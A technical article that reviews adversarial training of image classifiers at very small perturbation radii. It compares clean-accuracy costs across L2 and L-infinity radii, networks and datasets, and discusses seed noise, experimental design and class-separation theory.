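# Adversarial training at very small perturbation radii: effects on clean accuracy and transfer

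## What counts as a very small perturbation radius?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to inputs that an algorithm has altered to make the model fail. Researchers developed it to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that they look ordinary to a person, but which the model gets wrong, often with high confidence. The defence works, but models trained this way tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images. How many more depends heavily on the perturbation radius, written ε, which is the largest alteration the training allows. Most researchers set ε to one of a few conventional values. At radii far below those values, the measured loss of accuracy is close to zero, some studies report gains, and the resulting networks often make better starting points for other tasks.

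A very small perturbation can still change a model's output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every value in an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They explain the effect using a model that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Shifting every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by εmn. A photograph supplies well over a hundred thousand inputs, so shifts too small to see in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the output.

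### The two training objectives

Write x for an image, y for its correct label, θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Standard training minimises the average loss over the data:

> minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, which puts a maximum inside the average:

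> minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size. The inner maximum is the loss under the most harmful perturbation within the radius ε, given the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The label stays the same throughout. At ε = 0, δ must be zero, so the formula reduces to standard training.

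Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image a little at a time. One step is

> new x = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L) ]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, a return to the allowed range around the original image.

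For CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value move by at most 8 grey levels on the 0–255 scale and took seven steps of 2 levels each. If a pixel value starts at 120, random noise within the limit might first move it to 125. The network then processes the noisy image, and the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss for each of the image's 3,072 values. If that direction is up for this value, the first step moves it to 127. If the next gradient has the same sign, the second step moves it to 129, which is 9 levels above the original, so the projection puts it back to 128. After seven steps, the image is at a point in the allowed range where the loss is high. The weights change only after that, by one ordinary gradient update computed on the altered image. The next batch goes through the same routine with the new weights.

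If the loss is smooth and the maximum is found exactly, Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies treating the altered image as fixed during the weight update. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for a real network, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The choice of attack also matters less at small radii. The loss is often nearly linear close to an image, and the same researchers found that where it is, a single step of full length ε produces adversarial examples close to those of PGD. This step is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

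### Adversarial images alone, or mixed with clean ones

The objective above is adversarial-only training, which replaces every training image with an altered one. The older method, now often called co-training, mixes clean and altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues added half the loss on the clean image to half the loss on its altered copy. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) generalised this for ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, with one setting for the number of adversarial images in each batch and another for their weight in the loss.

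The name a paper gives its training method does not show which loss it used. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) calls a half-and-half loss "adversarial training". *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reserves "classic" for the adversarial-only version and compares it with TRADES, which combines the usual classification loss with a penalty on any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and altered images.

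The distinction matters here because claims of higher clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right) often come from co-training. Goodfellow and colleagues used a mixture to cut a network's error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but their radius was very large, at a quarter of the full pixel range. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained one ImageNet network on adversarial images alone and got 78.2% clean accuracy, against 81.7% with standard training. The improvements they reported came from training on a mixture.

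In co-training, the network is trained on clean images throughout, so high clean accuracy is weak evidence about how much the perturbation radius ε reduces that accuracy. Co-training also has two settings, the radius and the share of adversarial images, so a few adversarial images at a large radius and many at a small one could both be called "weak" adversarial training. Training only on adversarial images, with everything except ε held fixed, better isolates the effect of the radius.

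### Two norms with very different scales

A radius means little until one says how to measure the alteration. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and researchers usually give it in units of 1/255, one grey level. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square the change in every pixel value, add the squares, take the root. L2 radii assume pixel values that run from 0 to 1. (Under an L2 limit, a PGD step moves along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole alteration when it gets too long.)

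A 224×224 colour image, the usual ImageNet input, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 perturbation of length 0.05, spread evenly, therefore changes each value by 0.05/388 on a 0–1 scale, or about 0.03 grey levels. An L-infinity perturbation that changes every value by the full 0.5/255 has an L2 length of 388 × 0.5/255, or about 0.76, which is about 15 times 0.05.

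Much of the evidence on small radii comes from networks trained for *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020). The smallest radii in that paper were 0.01 in L2 and 0.5/255 in L-infinity, which are far from equivalent. Its ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, lost 0.2 points of clean accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.05 and 2.1 points at an L-infinity radius of 0.5/255.

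For a 32×32 image the count is 3,072 values and the square root about 55, so the two scales lie closer together.

| Image | Radius | Change per value if spread evenly (grey levels) | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | L2 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 224×224 | L-infinity 0.5/255 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 224×224 | L-infinity 4/255 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 32×32 | L2 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 32×32 | L-infinity 1/255 | 1 | 0.22 |
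| 32×32 | L-infinity 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 |

These conversions only give a sense of scale. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.05 can apply all of it to a single value, changing that value by nearly 13 grey levels. Perturbations of equal length can also differ in how much harm they do. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), a study of attacks that tamper with training data, uses the same conversion and notes that L2 attacks at the converted length are often less successful than the L-infinity attacks they stand in for.

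An 8-bit file cannot record a change of 0.03 grey levels per pixel, because rounding would remove it. A perturbation spread that thinly exists only in the floating-point numbers that reach the network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is not rational for a classifier to respond to changes finer than the precision of its inputs. If that is right, stability at such a radius should be easy to achieve.

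There is no agreed threshold for a "very small" radius. A workable convention is to include L2 radii of about 0.1 or less on ImageNet-sized images and L-infinity radii of one grey level or less on 32×32 images. An L-infinity radius of half a grey level on ImageNet is arguably very small too, but it allows perturbations with L2 norms well above 0.1.

### The usual radii and what they cost

The conventional values are much larger. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests models against a fixed set of attacks and reports their robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the radius. The leaderboard uses L-infinity 8/255 and L2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, and L-infinity 4/255 for ImageNet. These thresholds come from earlier literature, where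 researchers picked them so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the radius, a criterion that doesn't involve clean accuracy.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) still trains at the conventional radii of 8/255 and, in L2, 128/255 (about 0.5). The L2 radii used to test ImageNet models are also large. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used 2 in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, forty times the 0.05 in the worked example.

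MadryLab, the research group behind a widely used software library for adversarial training, publishes ResNet-50 models that illustrate how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 95.25% with standard training, 90.83% with adversarial training at an L2 radius of 0.5, and 87.03% at an L∞ radius of 8/255. On ImageNet, adversarial training at an L∞ radius of 4/255 lowers clean accuracy from 76.13% to 62.42% and raises robust accuracy at that radius from nearly zero to about a third. The group reused its standard training settings for the adversarial runs without tuning them, so a more careful recipe might do better.

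The dataset matters as much as the radius. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18 with the same recipe on three datasets. Going from standard training to adversarial training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 points on CIFAR-10, 19.8 on CIFAR-100 and 8.9 on Tiny-ImageNet.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) is the widest survey of how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of a standard-trained model from the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models on four RobustBench tracks. The fairest of several comparisons matches models by architecture, which was possible for 184 of them. About half of those had no published figure for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a closely related one.

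| Track | Models | Mean loss, all architecture matches (points) | Mean loss, exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Clean accuracy drops least on the L2 track, which fits the idea that a weaker constraint reduces it less, though a radius of 0.5 is still far from very small.

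Bunzel counts two robust models that beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on the CIFAR-10 L2 track and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The paper's numbers contain a third, also on the L2 track, that wins by 0.17 points. None of these is good evidence of a gain. The CIFAR-10 baselines use a related architecture, not the same one as the robust models, and every robust model on that track with an exactly matched baseline scores below it, the closest by 0.84 points. The ImageNet baseline uses weights trained with an older recipe, although better recipes for standard training are available.

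Bunzel did not retrain any models, so the comparisons all rely on baselines from published papers and public model collections, trained with whatever recipes their makers used. Roughly a quarter of the robust models on the largest track also had extra training data, which probably inflates their results. The baseline for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is 93.02%, but Hou and Liu got 95.09% with a network of the same name and no adversarial training. A two-point gap, whether from the recipe or some detail of the network, has little effect on a conclusion about losses of 8 or 17 points.

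At very small radii, differences in architecture and training recipe would obscure the effect of the radius. The disputed effects are mostly a few tenths of a percentage point, and an accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images already has a standard error of about 0.2 points. Only comparisons that hold the architecture and recipe fixed and change just the radius can settle much. It is still unclear whether the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training disappears at a small enough radius or only becomes too small for a test set to detect. Such comparisons could also show whether adversarial training ever improves clean accuracy over standard training of the same network.

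## How does clean accuracy change as the radius grows from zero?

The most detailed measurements come from Salman and colleagues, who trained ImageNet classifiers at ten L2 radii from 0 to 5. They were studying how well the networks transfer to other tasks, so they report the clean accuracies in an appendix with almost no discussion. These accuracies are still the best data on the question because only the radius changed in the training recipe.

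Every network was trained from scratch for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), with 512 images per batch. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. At radii above zero, the networks trained only on adversarial examples, made with three PGD steps of two-thirds of the radius ε each. Three steps total twice the radius, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed ball and then move along it.

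Four networks were trained at every L2 radius: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, WRN-50-2 (a ResNet-50 twice as wide), and WRN-50-4 (four times as wide). Their clean accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| L2 radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 | WRN-50-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 | 77.91 |
| 0.01 | 69.90 | 75.68 | 77.25 | 78.02 |
| 0.03 | 69.24 | 75.76 | 77.26 | 77.87 |
| 0.05 | 69.15 | 75.59 | 77.17 | 77.77 |
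| 0.1 | 68.77 | 74.78 | 76.74 | 77.64 |
| 0.25 | 67.43 | 74.14 | 76.21 | 77.10 |
| 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |

Clean accuracy falls by 13 to 24 points at a radius of 5. At radii of 0.05 and below, the largest drop is 0.64 points, and five of the twelve networks are more accurate than their standard-trained counterparts. These figures alone don't show that accuracy starts to fall only above 0.05, because a loss that grew steadily with the radius would also be very small at one hundredth of the largest radius.

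### Wider networks lose less

At a radius of 1, ResNet-50 lost 5.4 points of clean accuracy, WRN-50-2 lost 3.6 and WRN-50-4 lost 2.4. Each doubling of the width cut the drop by about a third at this radius and by about a fifth at a radius of 3. ResNet-18, the smallest of the four, lost the most at every radius from 0.03 up, apart from a tie with ResNet-50 at 0.1.

Salman and colleagues also trained six other architectures, but only at radii of 0 and 3. DenseNet-161 and ResNeXt-50 lost about 11 points. ShuffleNet and MNASNet, small networks meant for phones, lost roughly 20 or more. Larger networks may have more capacity to fit the altered images without losing accuracy on the originals, but the sweep was not designed to test that.

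If wide networks lose less clean accuracy than narrower ones at every radius, their loss at 0.05 would be harder to detect than ResNet-18's. A flat accuracy curve for a wide network would then be weaker evidence that there is a range of small radii with no loss.

The L-infinity runs have no flat part at all. (They leave out WRN-50-4, the most expensive network to train.)

| L-infinity radius | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WRN-50-2 |
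|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.79 | 75.80 | 76.97 |
| 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 |
| 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 |
| 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 |
| 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 |
| 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 |

Adversarial training at a radius of 0.5/255 (half a grey level) lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 3.7 points. It lowered WRN-50-2's by 1.15 points at 0.5/255, 2.32 at 1/255 and 4.62 at 2/255, almost exactly in proportion to the radius.

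This doesn't contradict the L2 results, because the two norms have such different scales. Interpolating in the L2 table shows that, for all three networks, an L-infinity radius of 0.5/255 reduced accuracy roughly as much as an L2 radius of 0.35 to 0.4. At that ratio, an L2 radius of 0.05 corresponds to an L-infinity radius of around 0.07/255, far below the smallest value in the sweep, so the L-infinity runs may have missed a range of small radii that don't reduce clean accuracy.

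### How much do two identical training runs differ?

The tables give one number for each network and radius, with no spread, so each has to count as the result of a single run. The random seed determines the starting weights, the order of the images and how they are cropped, so a different seed produces a slightly different network.

In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch 100 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, got the same standard deviation from 50 runs of ResNet-50, but considers it an underestimate because those runs all started from the same pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, where Picard did 500 full runs, the standard deviation was 0.20 points and didn't shrink once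 accuracy had levelled off.

If clean accuracy on ImageNet varies across runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14 points. Two such runs will then differ by more than 0.28 points about one time in twenty.

The finite test set also adds error. A network that classifies 76% of 50,000 images correctly has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50,000), or 0.19 points. This measures the uncertainty in how well the network would do on new photographs. It is too large for comparing two networks on the same test set, because an easy set of photographs would raise both scores. The uncertainty in their difference depends on the images that only one of them classifies correctly.

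Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out where the disagreements come from. Jordan trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and looked at individual test images. One image got the right answer in 36.2% of runs and another in 60.7%. If the two outcomes had nothing to do with each other, both would be right in 36.2% × 60.7% = 21.97% of runs. The actual share was 21.83%. Nearly all pairs of images behaved this way, as if each trained network flipped a separate weighted coin for every image. The variance of test accuracy between runs should then be

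> (1/n²) × sum over the test images of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and pᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points on CIFAR-10, and the measured value was 0.149.

Most of the difference in accuracy between seeds is due to chance on borderline images. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would vary between runs by only 0.033 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.034 points for 1,000 ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet.

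The same formula gives an estimate of how often two ImageNet runs disagree. A standard deviation of 0.10 points on 50,000 images implies an average pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of 0.05. Two runs of one recipe would then disagree on about 10% of the images, or 5,000, with one network right and the other wrong. On average, each network is right on half of these, and random variation in that split is enough to produce the 0.14-point standard deviation in the difference in accuracy between runs.

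These figures all come from standard training. Adversarial training at a small radius probably has a similar spread, but changing the training recipe can alter it. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images rose fivefold. Other quantities vary far more than clean accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten seeds for certified robustness, which counts only inputs where a proof rules out any harmful perturbation within the radius.

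### Is the flat part really flat?

ResNet-50 lost 2.64 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 5.37 at a radius of 1, or about 5.3 points per unit of radius in both cases. If accuracy fell at the same rate down to a radius of zero, radii of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 would reduce it by 0.05, 0.16 and 0.27 points. The observed losses were 0.12, 0.04 and 0.21 points.

Those predictions are off by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.06 points, while two identical runs typically differ by 0.14. The flat part of the ResNet-50 curve is therefore consistent with accuracy falling in proportion to the radius, but also with accuracy not falling at all, since none of the three measured drops is far from zero.

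The same calculation gives more mixed results for the other networks. Each network's rate is the average of its rates at radii of 0.5 and 1, and a minus sign means a gain.

| Network | Points lost per unit of radius | Predicted loss at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | Observed loss at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8.0 | 0.08, 0.24, 0.40 | −0.11, 0.55, 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 5.3 | 0.05, 0.16, 0.27 | 0.12, 0.04, 0.21 |
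| WRN-50-2 | 3.6 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.18 | −0.28, −0.29, −0.20 |
| WRN-50-4 | 2.6 | 0.03, 0.08, 0.13 | −0.11, 0.04, 0.14 |

WRN-50-4's accuracy loss closely matches the proportional prediction at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, while ResNet-18 lost more than predicted at both. ResNet-18's loss per unit of radius is highest near zero, at about 10 points for a radius of 0.1, compared with 8.6 at 0.5 and 4.8 at 5. If very small radii did not reduce accuracy, the loss per unit would be lowest near zero.

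WRN-50-2 is the only network that gained at all three small radii, but the three gains aren't independent because they are all measured against the same baseline run. If that run was 0.2 points low by chance, every gain is 0.2 points too large. The fair comparison is between the average of the three small-radius runs, 77.23%, and the single baseline of 76.97%. The difference is 0.26 points, with a standard error of 0.10 × √(1 + 1/3), or about 0.12, so the gain is a little over twice its standard error. A single network would show a difference that large by chance about one time in 35. The chance that at least one of four networks would do so is about one in ten.

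That result is weak evidence of a gain in WRN-50-2, but stronger evidence against a proportional loss, which would have averaged 0.11 points. The result differed from that prediction by three times the noise. ResNet-18 provides about equally strong evidence of a loss, because its accuracy fell by an average of 0.36 points over the three radii, which is three times the noise.

Pooling all four networks doesn't break the tie. The average loss at radii of 0.01 to 0.05 was 0.06 points, with a 95% interval running from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.18. Zero lies inside that interval, and so does the proportional prediction of 0.15. At 0.05 alone the average loss was 0.20 points, and its interval of 0.06 to 0.34 does exclude zero. Most of that loss is ResNet-18's, though, and the other three networks lost 0.05 points on average. (All these calculations assume the same seed noise of 0.10 points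 for every network.)

Accuracy at larger radii provides another test, which doesn't depend on differences of a tenth of a point. If ResNet-50 lost no accuracy up to a radius of 0.05 and then lost 5.3 points per unit of radius, its accuracy beyond 0.05 would follow a straight line. Extended back to a radius of zero, that line would be 0.27 points above the standard-trained network's accuracy. Any flat range followed by a steady decline would produce a gap in this direction.

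Clean accuracy tends to fall by less with each further increase in radius. If it instead held steady at first and then fell at a constant rate, a straight line fitted to the four radii from 0.1 to 1 would predict an accuracy at radius zero above the real baseline. The prediction is below the baseline for ResNet-18 (69.28% against 69.79%), ResNet-50 (75.37% against 75.80%) and WRN-50-4 (77.75% against 77.91%). For WRN-50-2 alone it is above (77.09% against 76.97%), and the difference is smaller than the noise.

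ResNet-50 shows what looks like a threshold between radii of 0.05 and 0.1, where it lost 0.81 points. That is three times the loss predicted by the rate of 5.3 points per unit of radius, and almost six times the typical difference between identical runs, so the seed alone probably doesn't explain it. But ResNet-18 had its largest early drop between 0.01 and 0.03, and WRN-50-4 had no sudden drop at small radii. A step is easy to find after the fact in four curves with ten points each, and a single run can also go wrong for reasons other than the seed, such as an interrupted job. Training two or three more ResNet-50s at 0.1 would show whether the step is real.

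### CIFAR-10 and other small images

The smallest radii in published sweeps are larger for small images than for ImageNet. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s in MadryLab's *robustness* library, clean accuracy falls from 95.25% with standard training to 92.77% at an L2 radius of 0.25, 90.83% at 0.5 and 81.62% at 1. The loss at 0.25 is 2.5 points, or about 10 points per unit of radius.

The smallest L2 radius in MadryLab's CIFAR-10 sweep, 0.25, is not small for an image of that size. A perturbation of that radius, spread evenly, changes every pixel value by more than one grey level. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values, so the same average change per value requires an L2 radius seven times larger. An L2 radius of 0.05 on ImageNet therefore corresponds to 0.007 on CIFAR-10, which is 35 times smaller than 0.25.

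Two papers from 2026 report L-infinity results for CIFAR-10. Hou and Liu trained a separate network at each radius from 0 to 8/255, using ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10 (28 layers, ten times the usual width). Liu, Chen and Zhang, in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, studied ways of altering photographs so that nobody can usefully train a model on them. As a control, they adversarially trained ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with seven PGD steps.

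| L-infinity radius | ResNet-18, Hou and Liu | WRN-28-10, Hou and Liu | ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 95.37 | 92.11 or 91.45 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 94.67 | – |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 93.22 | 88.31 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 90.91 | 86.41 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 86.40 | 80.59 |
| 16/255 | – | – | 60.15 |

The accuracies for ResNet-18 differ by several points between the papers, but the drops in accuracy from standard training agree fairly well. Liu and colleagues report drops of 3.8, 5.7 and 11.5 points at radii of 2, 4 and 8/255, if 92.11% is the baseline. Hou and Liu report 4.0, 6.6 and 11.0 points at the same radii. The choice of baseline matters more at small radii, where the drops are smaller. Liu and colleagues give two accuracies for standard training of the same network with the same basic augmentation, presumably from separate runs. These differ by 0.66 points, which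 is nearly as large as the whole drop for WRN-28-10 at 1/255.

In Hou and Liu's sweep, ResNet-18 lost 2.0 points of clean accuracy at a radius of 1/255 and another 2.0 at 2/255, with no sign of a range without a loss of accuracy. WRN-28-10 lost 0.7 points at 1/255, less than the roughly 1.1 points it lost per additional 1/255 at larger radii. This 0.4-point difference is only a hint that accuracy falls more slowly near zero, because it comes from a single pair of runs and seed noise on CIFAR-10 is 0.15 to 0.20 points per run.

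Hou and Liu's other two datasets disagree sharply with each other.

| L-infinity radius | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.42 | 78.38 | 60.40 | 69.84 |
| 1/255 | 69.83 | 74.54 | 60.23 | 69.08 |
| 2/255 | 66.11 | 71.43 | 58.17 | 67.50 |
| 4/255 | 61.08 | 67.18 | 55.44 | 64.43 |
| 8/255 | 55.62 | 60.24 | 51.50 | 59.82 |

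Adversarial training at a radius of one grey level lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 5.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The Tiny-ImageNet curve comes closer than any other in the small-image data to showing a range of radii with no loss of clean accuracy, but the second grey level lowered accuracy by a further two points. The curve has only one run per radius, and Hou and Liu do not report the spread between seeds.

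Image size can't explain the contrast. Tiny-ImageNet images are 64×64, with four times as many values as a CIFAR image, so the same L-infinity radius allows perturbations twice as long in L2. If L2 length alone determined the loss in clean accuracy, Tiny-ImageNet should lose more than CIFAR. If there is a radius below which adversarial training doesn't reduce clean accuracy, it depends on the dataset.

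The effect of width also differs on Tiny-ImageNet. At every radius, the wider network lost less clean accuracy than the narrower one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but slightly more on Tiny-ImageNet. However, its clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet started nine points above the narrower network's, so it had more to lose.

Clean accuracy also depends heavily on the training recipe. At an L2 radius of 3 on ImageNet, MadryLab's ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 57.90%, and Salman and colleagues' has 62.83%. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the figures are 47.91% and 54.53%. The standard-trained versions differ by only 0.33 points. Training at an L2 radius of 3 therefore lowers the clean accuracy of the same architecture by 18 points under MadryLab's recipe and 13 under Salman and colleagues', and a threshold measured under one recipe may well differ under another.

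All of these papers, even those from 2026, use old network designs. There seems to be no published sweep of very small radii for vision transformers or other recent architectures, and none with repeated seeds at each radius. Training recipes have also improved. *ResNet strikes back* raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 80.4% by changing only the training recipe. Nobody appears to have checked whether the flat part of Salman and colleagues' curves remains with such a strong baseline.

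### What experiment would settle it?

An experiment would first need more than the usual three seeds. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares variants of an image-recognition system over three seeds each. The average differences in accuracy were 0.03 to 0.13 points, but the 95% intervals extended 0.7 to 1.8 points on either side. The intervals are wide partly because three differences give a poor estimate of their own spread, so the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. With ImageNet's seed noise, three pairs of runs would typically give an interval of ±0.35 points, which is wider than every effect in dispute.

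The number of runs needed depends on the size of the drop in clean accuracy one hopes to detect. The table below shows how many runs are needed at each radius, with the same number at radius zero, for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level. These figures are based on the proportional predictions for ResNet-50 and an assumed standard deviation of 0.10 points per run.

| L2 radius | Predicted cost (points) | Runs needed at each radius |
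|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.27 | about 4 |
| 0.03 | 0.16 | about 8 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | about 64 |

Experimenters can show that any drop in clean accuracy is smaller than a threshold they consider negligible, but no number of runs can prove that the drop is zero. Getting a 95% interval of ±0.05 points takes about 31 runs at each radius.

The baseline should have more runs than any other radius because every comparison uses it. A standard rule for comparing k treatments with one control is to give the control √k times as many runs as each treatment. With seven nonzero radii and eight runs at each, the baseline needs about 21 standard-trained networks. Those runs should also use the same attack code, with ε set to zero, so that an incidental software difference isn't mistaken for an effect of the radius.

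This experiment is feasible. With three attack steps, each adversarial run takes about four times as much compute as a standard one, so 56 adversarial runs and 21 baselines take about as much as 245 standard runs. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet. A convincing experiment would have to include at least one wider network, because the case for a range of radii that doesn't reduce clean accuracy rests mainly on those networks. ResNet-18 would take the least compute to test, but its clean accuracy already drops visibly at 0.03.

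The spacing of the radii matters as much as the number of seeds. The drop in clean accuracy could be proportional to the radius, proportional to its square, or zero up to some threshold. If it is proportional to the square, ResNet-50's observed drop of 1.02 points at a radius of 0.1 implies drops of 0.26 points at 0.05 and 0.01 points at 0.01. Distinguishing a drop of 0.01 points from zero would need about 1,600 runs at each radius, so very close to zero, a squared relationship and a threshold are practically the same. They differ at larger radii, where a threshold would produce a kink in the curve and a squared relationship would produce a smooth bend. Salman and colleagues tested no radius between 0.05 and 0.1, where ResNet-50's accuracy dropped, so runs at 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08 would be more informative than another run at 0.01.

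Using the same training recipe at every radius, as Salman and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the radius, but the recipe can still suit some radii better than others. *ResNet strikes back* found a similar problem when comparing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 won by 79.9% to 79.6% under the recipe tuned for it, but lost by 79.2% to 80.4% under the one tuned for DeiT-S. A recipe tuned for standard training may therefore overstate how much accuracy a small radius loses, while a poorly tuned one may leave the baseline with a shortfall that weak adversarial training then makes up. The remedy is to tune the learning rate and weight decay separately at a few radii, using images outside the test set, and then run fresh seeds with the chosen settings.

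A larger test set could reduce the number of seeds needed. Most of the variation between seeds comes from chance differences on borderline images, so it shrinks as the test set grows, down to Jordan's floor of about 0.03 points per run. But suitable images are hard to find. ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected to match the original, has only 10,000 images, and the standard deviation between seeds on it was 0.23 points.

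Salman and colleagues released their networks, so anyone can check this without training new ones. Running the standard ResNet-50 and the one trained at radius 0.05 on the same 50,000 images would show how often each is right where the other is wrong. If errors are as independent as Jordan found, that count gives the noise for those two networks without relying on a figure from another training recipe.

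## Why might the cost appear only beyond some radius?

The measured curves can't show whether clean accuracy holds steady up to some radius or falls from the start, too slowly to detect. Theory can help narrow this down, because different causes of the loss imply curves of different shapes. Researchers have considered four possible explanations: the distance between classes, the weakness of the features that networks rely on, some models' exact fit to their training data, and sampling error that hides a small loss of accuracy.

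### The distance between classes

Suppose every photograph of a dog differs from every photograph of a cat by more than 2ε. The balls of radius ε around the dogs then don't touch the balls around the cats, so a classifier can label every point in every ball correctly. The objective of adversarial training at that radius therefore doesn't conflict with clean accuracy. A conflict appears only when ε exceeds half the distance between the closest dog and cat.

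Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance in four datasets. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L-infinity norm. The table converts their figures to grey levels. (SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into a few broad ones.)

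| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

A few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are exceptions. The distances from test images to training images of other classes are slightly larger, at 56 grey levels for CIFAR-10.

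Yang and colleagues also proved that when classes are separated, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. The classifier picks the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An unaltered cat image is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from the dog class. An alteration of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the altered image is still at least as close to the cat class as to the dog class.

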